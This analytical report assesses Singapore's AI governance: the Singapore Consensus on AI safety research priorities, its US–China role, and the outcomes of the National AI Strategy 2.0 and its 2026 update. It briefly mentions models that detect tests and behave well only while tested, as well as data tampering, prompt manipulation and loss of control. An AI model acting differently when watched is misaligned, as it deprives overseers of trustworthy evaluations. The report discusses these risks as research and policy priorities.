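Singapore's best-known contribution came from a second conference, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 26 April 2025. The exchange benefited from its timing, because a large machine learning conference had just brought some 8,500 participants to the city, and from the mood after the Paris AI summit that February. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan the exchange, told Euronews (2025) that the summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

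The outcome was the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a list of problems researchers should work on. It sorted the problems into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems people can trust, and controlling systems after release. The planners included Tegmark, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

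A second exchange, on 17–19 May 2026, updated the list. The resulting paper, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

The new version adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. If criminals can use AI to find weaknesses in a hospital's software, for example, researchers also need to help the hospital patch them faster. Another priority is to design tests that still work when a model can detect a test, since such a model may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, including that an agent should have no more access than its task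 requires.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that rivals might cooperate on this work because some AI safety research gives competitors little advantage and prevents accidents that would hurt everyone. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information while competing for customers. The argument is sound for some subjects, such as how to report incidents, but weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. A detailed test of how well a model can attack computer networks could also help someone make it better at such attacks. Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem by excluding areas of sensitive intellectual property.

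The Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document" and does not bind any company or government. It also concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A list of research priorities cannot supply those incentives, but it can attract money. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) welcomed "offers of funding" for the listed projects, without giving amounts.

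### Singapore as a bridge between the United States and China

Singapore's leaders like to present the country as a bridge builder. After a visit to China in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated that Singapore would keep building bridges and wanted to stay open to both American and Chinese technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*).

The Consensus is the best evidence for the claim. Researchers from competing American and Chinese companies met in Singapore twice and put their names to a common list while their governments were treating AI as a contest. The AI Verify Foundation also has members from both countries. But Britain had already brought the two countries together on AI safety at Bletchley. Both signed the Declaration there, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable next to Teo's on the programme.

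There is much less evidence that the meetings changed what the US or Chinese government does. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the two countries had established an AI dialogue. The United States had also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, trace the dialogue to talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing that May. They report no role for Singapore, though they quote a researcher there who doubted that the system would do much to slow the competition. Shared incident reporting was one of the priorities in the 2026 Consensus, so the scientists may have helped make the idea familiar, but Lim and Kok do not connect the two.

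Singapore's technical partnerships also favour Britain and the United States over China. It has joint work on testing with Britain and a mapping with NIST, and it joined the Bletchley testing statement, which did not include China. It has held a policy dialogue with China that covered AI safety, and China has since invited it to take part in the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In September 2026 Singapore was still considering the invitation, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026), and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on that body or on Pax Silica, an AI coalition led by the United States. Singapore is therefore more a host than a bridge, because it can offer a place where both sides are willing to talk, but they can also talk without it.

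Singapore has meanwhile begun to ask for more than talks. In the speech reported by Garekar, Balakrishnan raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change, and suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model. That same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies. At home, Singapore still relies mainly on voluntary guidance for AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration is aimed at frontier developers and the leading ones are elsewhere, which also means that Singapore gives up very little by joining it.

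## The National AI Strategy 2.0 and the results of its fifteen actions

Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched Singapore's second National AI Strategy, NAIS 2.0, on 4 December 2023 at the opening dinner of the Singapore Conference on AI. The strategy is mainly an economic plan, and AI governance is one part of it.

The first strategy, published in 2019, relied on national AI projects in fields such as education, healthcare and security. The government wanted these projects to show that AI was useful, according to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023). Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore's AI strategy 2.0 explained* credits the country's early investment in AI with about 150 research and development teams and 900 start-ups.

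*National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the government's reasons for a new strategy. AI had become more powerful and easier to use, and worries about its security had grown. Talent and resources were scarce, a few companies and countries held most of them, and other small countries were competing for the rest. The government therefore began to treat AI as something people must know rather than "a good to have". It also wanted Singapore to produce work that the rest of the world would value, and it moved from flagship projects to what it called systems.

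Under the project approach, a government that wants AI to read eye scans can fund one team with its own data and machines. The systems approach is to train engineers and arrange computing power that hospitals, banks and ports can all use. The systems approach may help many more organisations, but it is harder to judge because there is no single product to evaluate.

### Two goals and fifteen actions

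NAIS 2.0 has two goals. "Excellence" means becoming very good at a few chosen kinds of AI, and "empowerment" means helping people and businesses use AI with confidence and good judgement. The goals can compete for money, since a grant that brings a leading researcher to Singapore does little to help a small shop use AI.

The government sorted the work into three systems, ten enablers and fifteen actions, to be carried out over three to five years, which means by some point between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Smart Nation Singapore's *Harnessing AI for the public good* lists the actions, shortened here:

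| System | Enabler | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity drivers | Industry | 1. Attract company and sector centres of excellence; 2. Strengthen AI start-ups |
| | Government | 3. Make public services more productive |
| | Research | 4. Update national research plans |
| People and communities | Talent | 5. Attract top AI creators; 6. Raise the number of practitioners to 15,000 |
| | Capabilities | 7. Increase companies' use of AI; 8. Train workers sector by sector |
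| | Placemaking | 9. Establish an "iconic" AI site |
| Infrastructure and environment | Compute | 10. Significantly increase high-performance computing |
| | Data | 11. Build data services and privacy technology; 12. Open government data for the public good |
| | Trusted environment | 13. Keep regulation fit for purpose; 14. Raise the security baseline |
| | Leader in thought and action | 15. Be an international partner on AI |

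Only action 6 has a numerical target. Most of the others use verbs such as "strengthen" and "improve", so the government could report almost any activity as progress.

### Company centres and AI workers

A company's centre of excellence is a team that develops AI in Singapore. The government can offer grants, computing power and suitable rules to attract one. In the strategy, archived as AGORA's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), the government wanted these teams to own core AI products and go beyond "optimising business processes". There were at least 26 centres in May 2025, according to the Economic Development Board's *Singapore doubles down on AI with 800 new training spaces* (2025). A year later, the government counted more than 70 in its update to the strategy.

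Some of that growth may be due to a loose definition of the centres, which Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* describes as dedicated teams working on AI "to support business goals". Sea, which owns the shopping platform Shopee, builds its own models for search and advertising, much as the 2023 plan envisaged. The used-car marketplace Carro has used its centre to help employees build agents that simplify daily operations, closer to the work the government wanted to go beyond.

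Sector-wide centres let firms share development costs. The manufacturing centre, launched in September 2024, has supported close to 30 firms. It helped one of them, Sunningdale, develop a system for finding defects, and early trials suggest savings of more than S$150,000 a year for each product. The centre also offers a model that predicts when rotating machinery will need maintenance, which factories can adopt instead of building their own. A centre for construction and building management followed in February 2026.

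In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) divided AI talent into creators, practitioners and users. Creators do cutting-edge work, and practitioners are the data and machine-learning scientists and engineers who put AI into operation. Singapore had about 4,500 practitioners in 2023, according to EDB's *Singapore updates AI strategy with aim to contribute globally valuable breakthroughs*, so a target of 15,000 meant adding about 10,500.

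The 2026 update reports "good momentum" towards the target but gives no count. IMDA's last published figure appears to be from May 2025, when it put the number of AI professionals at more than 6,000. If IMDA counted the same occupations both times, Singapore had gained about 1,500 practitioners in a year and a half, one-seventh of the increase it needed. To reach 15,000 by the end of 2028, it would have to add about 2,500 a year, up from about 1,000.

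The 800 training places that IMDA announced along with that figure would cover less than a tenth of the gap. Hiring alone is unlikely to fill it. *Singapore's digital economy employs 222,000 and accounts for 20% of GDP* (Young, 2026) reports that the whole tech workforce grew by 3.8% in 2025, or about 8,200 people, although AI jobs were among the fastest-growing. Retraining is more promising. Experts quoted in SUTD's *Universities reskilling courses key AI workforce* (2023) expected most new practitioners to be locals who learned to build tools on existing models, and thought that tech workers from other fields could retrain. Whether Singapore meets the target therefore depends a good deal on how much training someone needs to count as a practitioner.

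The government's AI Apprenticeship Programme had produced 300 graduates by September 2023, according to Business Today's *Singapore To Triple AI Pool, Build Iconic AI Site* (2023). In 2026 an MP asked in Parliament whether the scheme's placement rate of over 90% reflected real demand or included graduates hired by AI Singapore (the national research and training programme) or its affiliates. MDDI gave no breakdown and referred the MP to an earlier answer on the scheme's progress.

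Since May 2026 the government has put more emphasis on "AI bilingual" workers, who know a profession well and can apply AI to it. It plans to train 100,000 of them in three years, starting with accountants and lawyers. This makes sense because AI now writes so much code, and an accountant probably knows better than a programmer which parts of an audit to automate. But "bilingual" is even harder to define than "practitioner", and the government may find it easier to count people who finish a course than those who work differently afterwards.

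### Computing power, data and a place to meet

Training and running AI models takes large data centres, and Singapore has little electricity, water or land to spare for them. It also has limits on its carbon emissions. Wong acknowledged that the country could not match the major powers in computing power and aimed only to meet its own needs.

The government controls much of this growth because it allocates data centre capacity. Operators apply, and officials compare the strategic, economic, technical and environmental merits of their proposals. A second round of applications was under way in May 2026. The government also planned a Digital Infrastructure Act that would raise minimum environmental standards for data centres. The government could in principle attach AI safety conditions to the capacity it grants, but the published criteria do not include safety.

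Most of the new computing power belongs to companies. Amazon Web Services is due to have invested S$23.5 billion in its cloud infrastructure and other business in Singapore by 2028, and Microsoft plans to spend S$7 billion on cloud computing and AI there by 2029. Public researchers have the supercomputer ASPIRE 2A+, which has 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the government planned to begin deploying a successor in 2026. Leading AI developers train their models on tens of thousands of such chips or more, so ASPIRE 2A+ is better suited to adapting existing models than to building the largest ones. The update gives no total for AI computing power in Singapore in 2023 or 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the increase was "significant", as action 10 requires.

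The government proposed to study a "data concierge", an office that would find the datasets a developer needs and negotiate access to them. A team predicting hospital admissions, for example, would not have to find out for itself which agency held the records and on what terms it might share them. Malay Mail (2023) noted at the launch that the government had not specified which data it would open. The 2026 update does not report on the concierge, but it does report changes to the Public Sector (Governance) Act that clarify how agencies may share data with outsiders for public policy purposes. The changes are due to take effect in the second half of 2026.

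The government has also tested technology that lets organisations learn from data without handing it over. In federated learning, for instance, hospitals each train a model on their own records and share only the resulting changes to the model. A government sandbox for such methods has supported nine uses in finance, healthcare and advertising.

The "iconic" AI site began as a modest pilot called Lorong AI, a co-working space named after the Malay word for "lane". It held more than 150 events in its first year and later added a second location in One-North, a business and research district. The larger site, Kampong AI, named after the Malay word for "village", was still a plan in May 2026. It is to combine homes and workplaces for researchers and companies.

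### The three governance actions

Action 13 contains most of the material on regulation in NAIS 2.0. The government promised to keep the Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify up to date, and to clarify who is responsible when several companies contribute to one AI system. It also promised to work with partners on alignment and on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. It would turn guidelines into technical standards, develop a domestic testing industry, and support trials of watermarks and of model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

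Under the same action, precautions would depend on the risk and the industry. The government contrasted AI that improves a video game with AI that helps managers choose job candidates. The hiring tool should face stricter requirements, even if both products use the same model, because its mistakes can keep someone from getting a job, whereas a mistake in the game may annoy a player.

Leaving this to each industry's regulator is difficult because AI products are used across industries. A company that sells one chatbot to a bank, a clinic and a tuition centre might face different expectations from two regulators and perhaps none from a third. The government planned a common platform where regulators would coordinate and compare their methods. Its 2026 update does not indicate whether the platform exists.

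Other parts of action 13 have advanced further. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in 2025, and the health authorities revised their own AI guidelines in 2026. Singapore is also helping to write an international standard for testing generative AI. The accreditation of testers in October 2026 was a step towards the promised testing industry.

Action 13 commits the government only to "consider" changes to the law. Wong argued at the launch that licensing AI systems only if they are proven harmless would probably choke off innovation. That is true, but few licences require such proof. Regulators approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits outweigh them, and they could judge AI systems similarly. Wong also warned that governments had taken a hands-off approach to social media and that "everyone is paying the price". That experience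 is a reason to regulate before all the harms are clear.

Action 14 covers the security of AI systems, which have the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of their own. For example, an attacker may tamper with a model's training data or manipulate its output with a carefully written prompt. The government planned to update its cybersecurity advice first, then develop standards and organise red teaming with companies. It published guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, later consulted on an addendum for agents, and in 2025 released a framework for the risks that agents pose. It has also built two tools for public agencies. Litmus tests a system before release, and Sentinel is meant to keep the system within safe limits afterwards.

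For action 15, the government preferred to "start small and move quickly" by working with individual partners before seeking wider agreements. The partnerships with Britain and the United States follow this pattern. The government also promised AI training and other help for the 108 members of the Forum of Small States, which Singapore convenes. Small countries can rarely afford their own AI testing agencies, so shared tools could help them more than another declaration of principles.

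In September 2025 Singapore launched the Singapore Digital Gateway, which offers policymakers in other countries more than 30 of its digital and AI resources. The update doesn't include the number of Forum members that have used them. Singapore also promises in the update to give Southeast Asia more practical help when it chairs the regional association ASEAN in 2027.

### Loss of control and existential risk

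In his launch speech, Wong predicted that machines would in time have human-level cognitive abilities and "the capacity for self-awareness and independent decision making". The strategy has much less on where this might lead, mentioning "fears around the loss of control and existential risks" only once, at the end of a range of concerns that begins with the quality of models. The government was "open to engaging with all perspectives" on these risks, but its first priorities were reliable and unbiased models, alignment with human and cultural values, and protection against misuse.

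Two of the fifteen actions, 13 and 14, are mainly about making AI safe and secure. Action 4, whose research plans include "responsible AI", and action 15, which covers diplomacy, are partly about it. None of the four assigns an agency to decide which abilities would be too dangerous or to prepare for an AI system that people cannot control, though the alignment research under action 13 comes closest.

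The number of actions is a crude measure of effort, and an economic strategy will naturally be mostly about the economy. Spending would be a better guide. The government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030, with responsible AI among several priorities, but the update does not show how much will go to safety, which could mean anything from a serious programme to a few grants. In September 2026 Wong, by then prime minister, wrote that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). Singapore would need to do considerably more than the 2023 actions to ensure such control.

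### The 2026 update and the use of AI by small firms

In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council, chaired by Wong, to direct its work on AI. It updated the strategy on 20 May. According to MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), the update kept the ten enablers, renamed "placemaking" as "ecosystem integration", and gave each enabler a new priority. Tech Edition's *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance* reported that Josephine Teo called the update a "double-click" rather than a reboot.

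The main addition is a set of national AI missions in advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity (transport and logistics). The missions partly reverse the 2023 move away from flagship projects, since the government is again choosing fields and setting problems for companies to solve. They are broader than the 2019 projects, however, because each is supposed to change a whole sector. The government may have found that general support for talent and computing was not enough to change how an industry works.

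Public servants have taken up AI quickly. More than 73,000 use Pair, the government's AI assistant, each month. The accounting regulator uses a tool that scans financial statements for possible problems, which has more than doubled its capacity to check them.

According to the update, AI use by small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Xinhua's *Singapore's digital economy grows to 112 bln USD in 2025* (2026) reports newer figures, which IMDA published in October 2026.

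| Firms using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEs | 4.2% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
| Larger firms | 44.0% | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 39.8 | 48.0 | 47.0 |

SMEs' use of AI grew more than fivefold in two years, but the gap between them and larger firms also widened, contrary to the strategy's promise to make AI "the great equaliser". The government has offered SMEs subsidised tools and advice, which may have helped. But chatbots became cheaper and better everywhere in the same period, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of these firms would have adopted AI anyway.

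Siew (2025), in *Amid worries of a bubble, Singapore grows AI adoption*, called the 2024 rate for SMEs "still-modest". PwC's *Helping SMEs sustain, not just adopt, AI will be key for Singapore* argues that small firms are no less ready for AI than large ones and face much the same obstacles, such as a lack of in-house expertise, but have fewer resources to deal with them. PwC sells advice on such problems, but the explanation is plausible. Sopri (2026), in *Adoption is not capability*, makes the more serious criticism that in many firms the whole AI capability rests on one person, so a firm counted as an adopter would lose that capability if the person resigned.

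Outside assessments of the strategy have been more favourable. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that advises governments, called it a "noteworthy demonstration" of effective AI governance in *From strategy to synergy*. The International Science Council's *Singapore AI* (2026) credits training and adoption programmes with making Singapore "one of the most AI-fluent nations in the world". The figures for workers support that description better than those for small firms. Xinhua reports that 86% of workers used AI at work in 2026, up from 78% a year earlier, but most SMEs had not adopted AI in 2025, so many of these workers are probably using it without much guidance from their employers.

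The update sets a target for the next stage of helping 10,000 SMEs move from experiments to regular use of AI over three years. The government has also kept adding training, and in August 2026 Teo announced almost 2,000 job and training places in AI and other technology work, according to Xinhua's *Singapore curates 2,000 AI job, training opportunities* (2026). In October, Wong told a business conference that Singapore would adopt AI at a pace that lets the benefits spread widely, and he urged employers to keep mentoring junior staff, according to Devaraj's *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (2026).
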